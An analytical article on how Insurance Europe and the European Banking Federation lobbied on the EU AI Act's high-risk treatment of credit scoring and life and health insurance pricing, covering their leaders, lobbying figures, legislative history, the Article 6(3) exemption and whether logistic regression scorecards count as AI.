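# Insurance Europe and the European Banking Federation: Lobbying on the EU AI Act and the AI Liability Directive

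## The two federations, their leaders and the rules at stake

Insurance Europe and the European Banking Federation (EBF) represent Europe's insurers and banks in Brussels. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 1 August 2024. Its list of high-risk uses includes two everyday activities of the federations' members, pricing life and health insurance and scoring people for credit, and both lobbied the EU institutions to narrow that treatment. Insurance Europe also called for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal to make it easier to claim damages for harm caused by AI. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

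### Members and positions

Both federations are made up of national associations, which individual insurers and banks join. In its response to a Commission consultation on AI in finance, Insurance Europe (2024) said it had 37 member associations, whose insurers account for around 95% of European premium income, employ more than 920,000 people and have over €10.6 trillion invested. The membership had grown to 39 by the time Insurance Europe published *How data-driven innovation can enhance financial inclusion and benefit policyholders and society* (2025). The EBF's national associations together have some 3,500 member banks, including the region's largest commercial banks (EBF, 2025). The EBF shares the job of representing bank employers with the European associations of savings banks and cooperative banks.

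Insurance Europe's *Working bodies* describes the committees and working groups in which the federation forms its views. Experts from the national associations exchange information there and, where they can, work towards a common position. They may not discuss any single company's pricing or conduct. According to Insurance Europe's *Transparency commitment*, the federation agrees its industry positions with its members, and its papers do reflect national differences. For instance, private insurers in some member states provide workers' compensation as part of the social security system, and Insurance Europe argued in its 2024 consultation response that the AI Act's rules on public benefits should not apply to them.

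The EBF's executive committee sets its priorities and courses of action and reports to a board. The committee's members are the directors, secretaries general and chief executives of national banking associations from 32 countries, according to *María Abascal, new Chair of the Executive Committee*, published by Spain's banking association, AEB. The president, by tradition the serving chief executive of a large international bank, guides strategy in a non-executive role, while a full-time chief executive runs the Brussels office. An older EBF press release calls the president, the chief executive and the committee chair the federation's "leadership troika".

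### Leaders and staff

Michaela Koller, Insurance Europe's director general for 18 years, led the federation throughout its lobbying on the AI Act, from the Commission's proposal in 2021 to the final votes in 2024. Thea Utoft Høj Jensen succeeded her on 4 November 2024, three months after the Act entered into force (Insurance Europe, 2024). The remaining argument, over guidance, delay and amendment, fell to Jensen. She had spent five years at FTI Consulting, where she headed the financial services practice in Brussels (Musselwhite, 2024, *Insurance Europe appoints Thea Utoft Høj Jensen as director general*). Before that, she negotiated financial services laws for Denmark in the Council (Insurance Europe, *Team*).

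The presidency changed hands in the same year. Andreas Brandstetter, head of the Austrian insurer UNIQA, was already president in May 2019, when he welcomed Frédéric de Courtois as a new vice-president (Intelligent Insurer, *Generali's Frédéric de Courtois named new vice president of Insurance Europe*, 2019). On 30 May 2024 the members unanimously elected de Courtois to succeed him for three years (Insurance Europe, 2024), so his term runs to spring 2027. De Courtois, an actuary, was then deputy chief executive of the French insurer AXA. He has left that post and now chairs AXA Climate and advises AXA's chief executive, according to *Frédéric de Courtois*, a profile by EIOPA, the EU's supervisory authority for insurance and pensions.

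The EBF has had less turnover in its chief executive's post than in the posts above it. Wim Mijs became chief executive in 2014, and the European Commission's *Wim Mijs* lists him in the post. He had led the Dutch banking association for seven years and, earlier, ran the EU liaison office of the bank ABN AMRO. Christian Sewing of Deutsche Bank was president for the two years to the end of February 2025, which included the last round of negotiations on the AI Act. Slawomir Krupa of Société Générale succeeded him on 1 March 2025. María Abascal, director general of the Spanish Banking Association, has chaired the executive committee since 1 January 2025. EBF (2024) gave her term as two years, so it ends in December 2026.

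Policy advisers below the leaders are the named contacts on the AI papers. In 2021 the EBF's contact on the AI Act was Liga Semane. Her counterpart at Insurance Europe is Arthur Hilliard, a senior policy adviser. He is the contact for the 2024 consultation response and for Insurance Europe's *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025). He works in the conduct of business department under William Vidonja, whose remit includes digitalisation, data protection and insurance distribution.

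The leaders have said little in public about AI rules. On his election Krupa asked for a "regulatory approach that balances financial stability with economic growth and competitiveness", and Abascal and de Courtois also made competitiveness their theme when they took office. In *Time for Europe to harness the full potential of insurance*, a joint statement by de Courtois, Jensen and Insurance Europe's vice-president, Alexander Sarrigeorgiou, opens with the sector's contribution to growth. None of the fifty or so items that the EBF posted or updated in its media centre between February and mid-July 2026 has AI in its title; most concern capital rules, sustainability reporting, money laundering and simplification. National associations agreed the federations' positions on AI and advisers wrote them down, so there is little basis for attributing them to Jensen, Mijs or any president personally.

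### Money and access

Lobbyists declare their own spending and staff in the EU Transparency Register, and the two federations' available figures come from different years. LobbyFacts is a website that republishes the register's data. Its *Insurance Europe* page lists spending of €6.5–6.75 million for 2020 and 35 lobbyists, all declared as full-time, and carries a warning that both numbers are high enough to suggest over-declaration. Its *European Banking Federation* (EBF) page lists €4.0–4.5 million for 2022 and 20 lobbyists, who add up to 11.6 full-time posts because nearly all of them declared half or three quarters of their working time. Some of the gap between the federations may be due to how each filled in the form.

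Companies and sector bodies that each declared at least €1 million together spent nearly €382 million on EU lobbying in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* (2026). Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, want a legally binding register because they believe only that would allow meaningful sanctions for false entries.

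The same groups counted access badges to the European Parliament, and Euronews (2025) reported 268 for Insurance Europe, behind only the chemical industry's council and BusinessEurope. This total probably adds up badges over many years, since Insurance Europe's staff page lists only 44 people, including four interns, and LobbyFacts at one point showed 14 accredited lobbyists.

The EBF's meetings with senior Commission officials, by contrast, seem to have focused on subjects other than AI. LobbyFacts lists 78 since November 2014. The entries from late October 2022 to January 2025, which cover the decisive negotiations on the AI Act, give subjects such as the digital euro, retail investment and sanctions, and none mentions AI. The list leaves out meetings with lower-ranking staff, who do much of the drafting, and with Parliament and national governments.

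### How the AI Act sorts uses by risk

FMA's *The AI Act in the Insurance Sector*, a guide from the Austrian supervisor, calls the AI Act a "uniform legal framework" for developing, selling and using AI systems in the EU. The Act applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system. Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Act and Insurance Sector* reproduces that definition: a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. How much ordinary statistics this definition covers matters a great deal to insurers and banks, whose pricing and scoring formulas are often decades old.

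For systems that meet the definition, the duties depend mainly on how the system is used. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet a long set of requirements. Some lower-risk systems have a duty of transparency. A chatbot, for example, must make clear to customers that they are dealing with a machine. All other systems carry almost no duties under the Act, but Chambers notes that insurers must still follow the governance and risk management rules of insurance law. EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025), addressed to national supervisors, covers how those rules apply to AI.

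An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its intended use appears in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including biometrics, employment, policing and the courts. Point 5, on essential services, includes credit scoring and life and health insurance. The Commission can add or remove uses under conditions set by the Act, without reopening the whole law.

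Article 6 lets a provider treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their economic situation, health or behaviour. Most credit scores fit that definition, as do many individually calculated life and health premiums, so the exemption is of limited use for the federations' main concern.

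A company's duties for a high-risk system depend on its role. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. A bank that buys a scoring model from a software firm is a deployer, while an insurer that trains its own model to price life policies is both. A deployer that puts its own name on a purchased high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, also takes on the provider's duties.

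Most of the work falls on the provider, and Articles 9 to 15 set out its core:

- a risk management process that runs through the system's whole life;
- training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and examined for bias;
- technical documentation, and automatic logs of what the system does;
- instructions that let the deployer understand the output and use it properly;
- a design that allows people to oversee the system and override it;
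- suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The provider must also run a quality management system, check the AI system against these requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and register the AI system in an EU database. For credit scoring and insurance, the provider does the check itself, with no outside body involved. Once the system is in use, the provider must monitor its performance and report serious incidents to the authorities.

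The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent staff, ensure that the input data it controls suit the purpose, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision, such as a refused borrower, can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Banks and insurers, unlike most private companies, must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using the system. The assessment covers how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm could follow, who will oversee it and what they will do if things go wrong. They must then notify the supervising authority of the result.

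Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment to the Act, has postponed the high-risk duties, so banks and insurers are still preparing for them.

The line between provider and deployer is awkward in practice. Insurance Europe told EIOPA in May 2025 that companies that buy a system often cannot see its training data or code. It asked that these companies only have to take reasonable steps to get the information from the provider. Insurance Europe fairly describes how firms buy software, but its members also build their own models, and it has an interest in keeping the deployer's share of the responsibility small.

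### How the institutions settle a text

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes laws. The Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which consists of ministers from the member states, must then adopt the same text. Each first works out its own version. In the Parliament, members propose amendments in committee. In the Council, national diplomats go through the draft article by article, as Jensen once did for Denmark. A federation of national associations has an advantage in the Council because each member association can talk to its own government.

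Once the Council and the Parliament each have a version, their negotiators meet with the Commission's in "trilogues" to merge the two. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council settled its version in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, and the negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Formal votes followed in spring 2024.

By the trilogue stage, lobbyists mostly back one institution's wording against another's. In *Insurance industry shares position on EU’s Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (2023), published during the trilogues, Insurance Europe asks for a definition of AI close to the OECD's and for the removal of insurance from Annex III. As a fallback, the accompanying paper, *Key messages in view of the ongoing trilogue discussions*, supports the Parliament's idea of letting providers show that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk,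 which was the origin of the exception in Article 6. Insurance Europe also objects to an exemption for micro and small providers, arguing that risk depends on what a system does and not on the size of the company that supplies it.

Lobbying continues after a law is adopted. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, but companies need technical standards and official guidance to know what its terms require. The Commission consults industry on both. Amendments such as the Digital Omnibus go through Parliament and Council again. A directive only binds member states to write its content into national law. The Commission can withdraw a proposal until Parliament and Council have adopted it, as it did with the AI Liability Directive in October 2025, three years after proposing it.

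## Whether insurance pricing and credit scoring should be high-risk

### How insurance came onto the list

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 treated credit scoring as high-risk but left out insurance. Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, added insurance in a compromise text seven months later, after 18 governments answered its request for written comments. The text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), had a new entry in Annex III for AI used in "insurance premium setting, underwritings and claims assessments". Underwriting is the decision whether to insure someone and on what terms. The entry therefore covered nearly every decision an insurer makes about a customer, in every line of business from life to travel insurance.

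Governments narrowed the insurance provision over the next year. PYMNTS (2022) described the choice of insurance uses as a "heated topic" in the Council, and the Czech presidency was still making changes in its last draft. The version that ministers adopted on 6 December 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), covers only "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" (individuals, not companies) in life and health insurance. It no longer covers claims handling, and it exempts micro and small firms for systems they put into service for their own use.

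The European Parliament adopted different wording in June 2023. Its text classed systems as high-risk if they decided, or materially influenced, whether a person was eligible for life or health insurance, and it did not exempt small firms.

The two wordings overlap a good deal but differ on pricing. If an insurer accepts every applicant and uses a model only to set premiums, the Council's wording clearly covers that model. Under Parliament's wording, the insurer could have argued that the model affected what people paid, not whether they were eligible. A court might have rejected that argument, because a premium an applicant cannot afford works much like a refusal.

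### Insurance Europe's case

Insurance Europe first objected to the procedure. On the day of the Council's vote, William Vidonja, Insurance Europe's head of conduct of business, complained in *Insurers criticise inclusion of sector in AI Act high-risk list* (2022) that insurance was the only sector, apart from a narrow entry on digital infrastructure, that the Council had added without a proper analysis or impact assessment. He argued that an assessment would have shown whether existing law already dealt with the risks.

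EIOPA had made much the same argument five months earlier. In *EIOPA letter to co-legislators on the Artificial Intelligence Act*, EIOPA's chair, Hielkema (2022), asked the EU institutions not to list insurance "at this stage" and to carry out a comprehensive impact assessment before deciding. She repeated the request in *Acting on AI*, an opinion piece that Insurance Europe published. Support from the sector's supervisor gave the complaint some weight. But the complaint is more about when the assessment should happen than about the size of the risk, since an assessment might have recommended the same entry.

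By September 2023 both the Council and Parliament had voted to list life and health insurance as high-risk. Insurance Europe still asked for their removal in its trilogue paper, but the paper's fallback positions were more useful. Insurance Europe argued that if lawmakers worried about people being shut out of insurance or discriminated against, the entry should target the decisions that shut them out, so it preferred Parliament's eligibility wording. The argument is coherent, because insurers ordinarily charge by risk and a rule aimed at exclusion need not cover every premium calculation. It is weakest where the price itself excludes people, which is most likely for applicants with serious illnesses.

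The paper proposed adding one exception to Parliament's wording, for insurance-based investment products. These combine an investment with some insurance protection, such as a guarantee or a payment on death or sickness. A saver may well compare one with an ordinary investment fund, whose provider has no high-risk duties for its pricing models, and Insurance Europe wanted the two treated the same. The case for equal treatment is strong when a product is nearly all savings, but weaker when the cover against death or sickness is substantial, because the insurer then has the same reason to assess the customer's health as for any life policy.

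Insurance Europe objected to the Council's exemption for small firms. This suited its members, which include large insurers that would have competed with exempt start-ups. The objection was also right, because being wrongly rejected by a model harms an applicant just as much when the insurer is small.

### The banks and credit scoring

Credit scoring was on the high-risk list from the start. In its *EBF response to the European Commission AI White Paper Consultation* (2020), the European Banking Federation (EBF) had argued that new AI-specific legislation was unnecessary. If the Commission went ahead anyway, the EBF wanted it to cover only applications that could cause serious harm, such as by putting people's lives at risk, and a refused loan would hardly have met that standard.

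In *Proposal for a regulation laying down harmonised rules on AI Act* (2021), the European Banking Federation asked lawmakers to narrow the proposal's high-risk entry on credit scoring, but did not request its deletion. It wanted the entry to cover only systems that evaluate access to credit and to leave out AI in "the wider credit process". It also asked for more guidance on which uses count as high-risk, so that banks developing new ones would know how they would be classified.

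Besides deciding whether to lend, a bank monitors existing loans, pursues late payments and calculates how much capital it must hold against losses. Mazzini and Bagni (2023), in *Considerations on the regulation of AI systems in the financial sector*, report that the EBA, the EU's banking supervisory authority, read the entry much as the EBF wanted. The EBA thought it should cover only scoring when a bank grants a loan, not the internal models banks use to estimate defaults and losses for their capital calculations.

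The same account shows why that line is hard to draw. Banking law has a "use test", which requires a bank to use its internal ratings to approve credit and manage risk as well as to calculate capital. A single rating model can therefore help determine both who gets a loan and how much capital the bank must hold. For this reason, the EBA accepted that the AI Act could affect capital models indirectly. Mazzini worked on the AI Act at the Commission, so he writes with knowledge of it but not as a detached observer.

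The EBF's other main request was for "same activity, same risks, same rules". It feared that a bank and a non-bank lender using the same kind of scoring system would answer to different authorities with different expectations. The Commission's draft also exempted small-scale providers that built credit scoring systems for their own use. According to Mazzini and Bagni, Parliament deleted this exemption at the request of stakeholders who invoked the "same rules" principle. The EBF was probably among them.

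Hielkema also appealed to "same risk, same rules", but to ask that small insurers be treated like small firms in banking. At the time, the draft exempted small firms from the credit scoring entry. The Council extended this exemption to insurance, while Parliament abolished it.

### The case for listing them

Supporters of a high-risk listing based their case on how a refusal affects people. The Commission included credit scoring because a score can determine a person's access to money and to housing, electricity and telecommunications. Mazzini and Bagni group life and health insurance with credit scoring, as uses of AI that can directly affect rights such as those to housing or health. They class models for capital requirements separately, as mainly of economic interest.

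Discrimination was the other main concern, and it can arise unintentionally. If a bank has rarely lent to people in a district, its records contain few examples of borrowers there who repaid. A model trained on those records may give the next applicant from there a low score, and if the bank rejects the applicant, it gathers no evidence to correct the score. Deleting ethnic origin from the data does not solve the problem if the postcode carries much of the same information.

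BETTER FINANCE (2024), which represents individual investors and other users of financial services, warned the Commission that AI can perpetuate bias in both credit scoring and insurance pricing. It wanted firms to explain to customers, not only to supervisors, how their systems reach decisions. It also wanted customers to be able to request human review of any AI-driven financial decision, including those outside the two listed areas. It would hold the bank or insurer liable for harm caused by a purchased system, rather than let it blame the supplier.

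Insurers are allowed to use facts about people that many other businesses cannot, such as age and disability, the examples Hielkema gave. EIOPA saw this as a reason to leave the rules to insurance supervisors, who know how actuaries work. It can also be a reason for caution, since people cannot change a diagnosis and may have to disclose it to get cover. In its letter, EIOPA acknowledged that AI brings new risks, mentioning systems that learn with little human intervention, and cited a 2019 review in which 31% of the participating motor and health insurers were already using AI.

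*Voting Advice* (2023), by Health Action International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, recommended that members of Parliament support the entry on eligibility for health insurance. Three months later, Insurance Europe settled on the same wording, which it considered the least bad option. The negotiators dropped the eligibility test even though both groups accepted it.

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, trade unions and civil society groups, wanted to go beyond the high-risk list. FinTech Futures' *Regulate or ban* reports that the committee asked for the ban on social scoring to cover private organisations such as loan and mortgage providers. Catelijne Muller, speaking for the committee, wanted to prohibit the use of information that is not reasonably relevant or proportionate to the assessment. Under that rule, a lender could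 consider an applicant's income and debts but presumably not their friends. The Council extended the ban to private bodies in the same November 2021 text that first added insurance to the high-risk list. The adopted Act keeps that extension but still allows ordinary credit scoring.

High-risk status allows both credit scores and premiums based on health. A life insurer may still charge a smoker more if it meets the duties on data, documentation and human oversight. The dispute is over how much insurers must do to show that they distinguish fairly between risks, so it does little for their case to point out that their business depends on making such distinctions.

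### What the adopted text covers

The negotiators took Parliament's wording for credit and the Council's for insurance. Point 5(b) covers AI systems intended to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those for detecting financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" for life and health insurance, as EIOPA's *Regulatory framework applicable to AI systems in the insurance sector* records. The Digital Omnibus left both entries unchanged.

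| Request | Adopted text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance Europe: leave insurance out | Annex III lists life and health insurance, but no other line | Refused |
| Insurance Europe: cover only decisions on eligibility | Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing | Refused |
| Insurance Europe: exempt insurance-based investment products | Point 5(c) has no such exemption | Refused |
| Insurance Europe: no exemption for small firms | Neither entry exempts small firms | Obtained |
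| Insurance Europe: let providers show that a listed system poses no significant risk | Article 6(3) allows this on four grounds, but never for profiling | Partly obtained |
| EBF: cover only systems that evaluate access to credit | Point 5(b) covers any evaluation of a person's creditworthiness | Refused |
| EBF: leave out the wider credit process | Fraud detection and capital calculations are out; other tools depend on whether they evaluate creditworthiness | Partly obtained |
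| EBF: same rules for banks and non-banks | Point 5(b) applies whoever does the scoring, though supervisors may differ | Obtained |

The two requests that succeeded in full both widened the law's scope. On small firms, the federations and consumer advocates wanted the same result, and Parliament had already voted for it when Insurance Europe published its paper. The requests to shrink the list of high-risk uses mostly failed, and the larger cut to the insurance entry, from all lines of insurance to two, was made in 2022.

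Under recital 58, part of the Act's preamble, capital calculations should not count as high-risk. Point 5(b) itself exempts fraud detection. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a tool that spots forged identity papers or altered income statements. The tool's main purpose must be detecting fraud, but it then stays outside point 5(b) even if a bank later uses its findings to judge creditworthiness. The exception does not cover anti-money-laundering systems, but these are high-risk only if they also assess creditworthiness. Insurers have no matching exception for detecting fraudulent claims and hardly need one, since the insurance entry no longer includes claims handling.

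### The exemption for low-risk systems

Article 6(3), which exempts some listed systems from high-risk status, grew out of two different tests. The Council's 2022 text exempted a system whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. According to Chambers and Partners' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament's version treated a listed system as high-risk only if it also posed a significant risk of harm. In September 2023, while Insurance Europe was backing Parliament's version, the Council of the EU (2023) was preparing a compromise from elements of both for talks on 2 and 3 October.

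The adopted article has four grounds, and a provider needs only one of them:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

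This is narrower than the open test of significant risk that Insurance Europe had supported, under which an insurer could have argued that its pricing model was accurate, well supervised and therefore safe. The European Commission treats the four grounds as exhaustive and reads them narrowly, without separately assessing how dangerous a system is. Having a human sign off the result does not by itself exempt a system. Under the text of Article 6 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider decides whether a system is exempt, but must document that decision before the system goes on the market and must register.

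A system that meets one of the grounds for exemption is still high-risk if it profiles people. Sorting people by age or sex does not necessarily count as profiling, but sorting them by age to predict when they will die almost certainly does, because the purpose is to predict something about each person.

A life insurer might use a model to price one year of cover worth €200,000. From age, smoking habits and medical history, the model estimates one applicant's chance of dying within the year at 0.1% and another's, after treatment for a heart condition, at 0.4%. The expected claims are €200 and €800, and the insurer adds its costs and margin to each. If the model meets the Act's definition of AI, it is high-risk. It falls under point 5(c) because it assesses risk and sets prices for individuals. It also evaluates their health, which is profiling, so it can't use the exemption for procedural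 or preparatory tasks. Even without the profiling rule, it probably wouldn't qualify for that exemption, because its calculation produces the premium.

The same insurer might use a second tool to condense a 60-page medical file into two pages for a human underwriter. The European Commission describes a similar system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. It considers that system exempt because it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The insurer's tool could be exempt for the same reasons. It would lose the exemption if it also rated the applicant's heart risk or suggested a surcharge, because it would then be evaluating the person.

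The analogy depends on the underwriter going back to the file. Insurers buy such tools largely to save the time this takes, and an underwriter who reads only the summary will miss whatever the tool left out. If the insurer bypassed the underwriter and fed the summary straight into the pricing model, the draft guidelines would treat the two tools as one high-risk system.

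## Whether existing financial rules already cover the risk

Both federations argue that the AI Act repeats duties their members already have. The EBF wanted "no duplication" in its first comments on the Commission's 2021 proposal, which appear in Finextra's *EBF calls for regulatory clarity over proposed EU-level AI rules*. Insurance Europe made the argument more fully in October 2025 and repeated it in March 2026 in *Digital Omnibus*, its position paper on amending the AI Act and other digital laws.

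### The laws the federations rely on

Several laws already apply to a bank's or insurer's models, although most of them were not written with AI in mind:

- Solvency II, the EU's law on insurers' capital and governance, requires sound risk management and internal controls. Insurers remain fully responsible for work they outsource.
- The Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD), on how insurance is designed and sold, requires insurers to treat customers honestly and fairly and to offer products that fit their needs.
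- Banking law requires banks to control the risks of their lending, and consumer credit law obliges lenders to check that a borrower can repay.
- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their data and restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect them.
- The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to protect their IT systems against failures and attacks, including systems they buy from others.

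In its March 2026 paper, Insurance Europe matched individual articles of the AI Act to existing rules, pairing the one on risk management with Solvency II's rules on governance, DORA's on IT risk and the IDD's on product design. An insurer could sensibly run one process for all of them, but they address different harms. Solvency II mainly ensures that insurers can pay claims. If a pricing model overestimates the risk of a small group of applicants, the insurer charges them too much, which, if anything, improves its solvency. The AI Act requires the provider to look for harm to the applicants.

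Insurance Europe's other pairing is less convincing. It matched Article 13 of the AI Act with Article 18 of the IDD and the GDPR's rules on informing people about their data. Article 13 covers what the provider of a system tells the company that uses it, while Article 18 covers what insurers tell customers, such as the insurer's identity and how to complain. An insurer could comply with the IDD and the GDPR and still know very little about a model it had bought.

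The October 2025 paper also cited Solvency II's data quality rules. These apply in particular to the data used to calculate technical provisions, the money an insurer sets aside for future claims. Data can be good enough to estimate that total and still include too few people with a rare illness to price their cover fairly.

Banks have a better case that existing rules cover the risk. Under the EBA's 2020 guidelines on loan origination, banks that use automated scoring should already understand their models, check their data and guard against bias. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which began to apply on 20 November 2026, lets people ask for human review and an explanation when a lender assesses them automatically. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender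 relies heavily on it. A refused borrower therefore already has several of the AI Act's protections. The AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone is refused, and it places most of them on the provider, which may be a software firm that no banking supervisor oversees.

Insurance Europe relies on the GDPR to argue that the AI Act's duties are unnecessary, but it also wants to loosen the GDPR. In 2024, it named the GDPR and the IDD among the laws that could impede AI in finance. In March 2026, it supported a narrower definition of personal data and an easier test for fully automated decisions. Both changes may be reasonable, but they would weaken one of the laws its argument depends on.

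### What the supervisors concluded

In January 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA) set up a team to compare the AI Act's high-risk requirements with EU banking and payments law, focusing on creditworthiness and credit scoring, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA letter on outcome of EBA's EU AI Act mapping exercise* (2025). The EBA found no significant contradictions. It considered the AI Act complementary to banking law, which in its view already provides a comprehensive framework for managing risk.

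Insurance Europe cited the EBA's work and a statement by EIOPA as recognizing that financial law provides "robust safeguards" for AI. This fairly summarizes half of the EBA's conclusion, but the other half is less helpful to the federations. Two laws are not redundant just because a bank can comply with both.

The AI Act makes some allowance for overlap with financial law. Under Article 17(4), a bank or insurer that follows its governance rules meets most of the duty to run a quality management system, but must still cover risk management, monitoring after launch and the reporting of serious incidents. Article 18(3) lets the firm keep the technical documentation with the records that financial law requires. Financial supervisors will normally enforce the high-risk rules against the firms they already oversee. In March 2026, Insurance Europe asked for governments to appoint them without delay.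 The Act makes no similar allowance for its requirements on bias in training data, human oversight or accuracy, which are most directly connected with unfair treatment.

EIOPA's 2025 opinion gives the insurers' argument some support. It covers insurance AI that is neither banned nor high-risk under the AI Act, and it uses Solvency II and the IDD as the basis for expectations on fairness, data, record-keeping, explanations and human oversight. Evidently a supervisor can interpret older laws to require much of what the AI Act requires. But EIOPA needed a new opinion to do so, and the opinion leaves national supervisors a good deal of discretion.

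In 2024 the Commission asked whether clarifying what supervisors expect of AI under existing financial law would help. Insurance Europe answered "No" for both high-risk and other uses. In October 2025 it did ask for guidance, but on where compliance with Solvency II and the IDD already satisfies the AI Act. The two positions are consistent if the aim is to have fewer duties. They are harder to reconcile with the claim that existing law can serve the AI Act's purpose, because that depends on insurers knowing what existing law requires of their models.

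The EBF's recent requests are more general. Its 2025 proposals for a simpler European framework, *Simply Competitive*, open with a complaint about excessive regulation. Later that year, the EBF set out its expectations for the Commission's work on bank competitiveness and mainly targeted capital requirements, according to Agence Europe's *European Banking Federation sets out recommendations for more competitive banking sector*.

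The European Banking Federation's *Response to Targeted Consultation on the Competitiveness of the EU Banking Sector*, dated 19 April 2026, discusses AI a little more. The EBF called the AI Act an example of premature regulation and complained that it overlaps with the GDPR on definitions, automated decisions, transparency and explanations. It wanted the EU to align general and financial laws, and to add no general requirements where a full set of financial rules, such as DORA, already exists. In its answers on digitalisation, it did not ask for changes to Annex III, the impact assessment or the start date.

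The EBF also wrote that AI Act duties could slow European banks down while competitors outside the EU face fewer constraints. It made this point in an answer about investment banking, where clients are mostly companies, so the high-risk entry for credit, which covers only individuals, has little to do with that business. Elsewhere in the response, the EBF said the regulatory framework should be updated for risks linked to AI models, data governance and model risk management, which is hard to reconcile with the view that existing rules already cover them.

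Finance Watch, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, reached the opposite conclusion to the federations. According to MLex's *Don't delay EU AI rules, address risks unique to retail finance* (2025), it wanted all AI used to provide retail financial services to be classified as high-risk, with further rules for dangers specific to finance that the AI Act could not adequately address. The European Parliament (2025), in a resolution on AI in finance, referred only to the two existing high-risk uses.

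### Whether a scorecard is AI

If ordinary statistical formulas are not AI, the AI Act does not apply to them, and most of the argument about duplication becomes unnecessary. The European Banking Federation (EBF) and six other associations pressed for such formulas not to be treated as AI in *Understanding Credit Scoring* (2024). The other associations represent cooperative and savings banks, fintech firms, consumer lenders, leasing companies and credit data firms. The EBF's website dates the statement 16 January 2023, but the text refers to the political agreement of December 2023, so the year should be 2024.

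The associations argued that lenders mostly use long-established techniques, such as logistic regression and decision trees, that are "rule-based", do not keep learning in use, stay within limits set by people and are easy to explain. Under a passage in Parliament's draft preamble, simple techniques could need regulating, "in particular" when combined with machine learning. The associations wanted to replace "in particular" with "only" and to name linear and logistic regression among the simple techniques.

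A small example shows why the two sides disagree. A logistic scorecard adds up points for facts about an applicant and turns the total, *s*, into a probability of default:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where e is about 2.718.

An applicant with a score of −3.0 has a default probability of 1 / (1 + 20.1), or about 5%. If a missed payment adds 1.1, the score rises to −1.9 and the probability to 1 / (1 + 6.7), or about 13%. A bank that refuses anyone above 10% would lend to the applicant without the missed payment but not with it.

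So far, the industry's description is accurate. A clerk could do the sum on a calculator, the same facts always produce the same answer, and the formula stays the same until someone changes it.

The analyst chose to include missed payments in the formula, but their weight of 1.1 came from past data, not from a programmer. Suppose that 47 of 1,000 past borrowers with clean records defaulted, compared with 130 of 1,000 who had missed a payment. The odds of default were 47 to 953 for the first group and 130 to 870 for the second, about three times as high. Fitting the formula to these records gives a weight equal to the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.1. If only 90 of the borrowers with a missed payment had defaulted, the weight would have been about 0.7. Real scorecards fit many such weights at once on the same principle.

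The adopted preamble excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". A scorecard follows fixed rules when the bank uses it, but people did not define all of them. Like a more complicated model, it can repeat the bias in past lending records, but a supervisor can read its weights directly, which makes the bias easier to find.

Logistic regression is one kind of generalised linear model (GLM). Insurers use other kinds to estimate how often customers will claim and how much the claims will cost. In 2024, Insurance Europe argued that GLMs fall outside the AI Act because they have no autonomy and do not adapt after deployment. The second reason is weak, since the Act's definition says only that an AI system "may" adapt. In October 2025, Insurance Europe asked the Commission to state that GLMs are outside the Act, this time emphasising inference and autonomy. Inference is the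 stronger argument, because the definition requires it and the law does not say how much fitting of weights to data counts as inference.

The Commission had by then addressed regression in its February 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI. They exclude systems that improve or speed up traditional optimisation methods, and give linear and logistic regression as examples of such methods. The Commission reasoned that these systems can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and that long-established use can be a sign of this. The passage favours the federations, but it is oddly worded and does not plainly exclude a credit scorecard fitted by logistic regression from the Act. The guidelines also call for a case-by-case assessment and do not bind the courts, so it is understandable that Insurance Europe asked again eight months later.

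The associations themselves say that lenders produce credit scores predominantly with these traditional techniques. Excluding these techniques would take most existing credit scoring out of the high-risk category, even though lawmakers specifically listed credit scoring as high-risk. It would also give banks and insurers a reason to keep simple models, which could make decisions easier to explain but sometimes less accurate.

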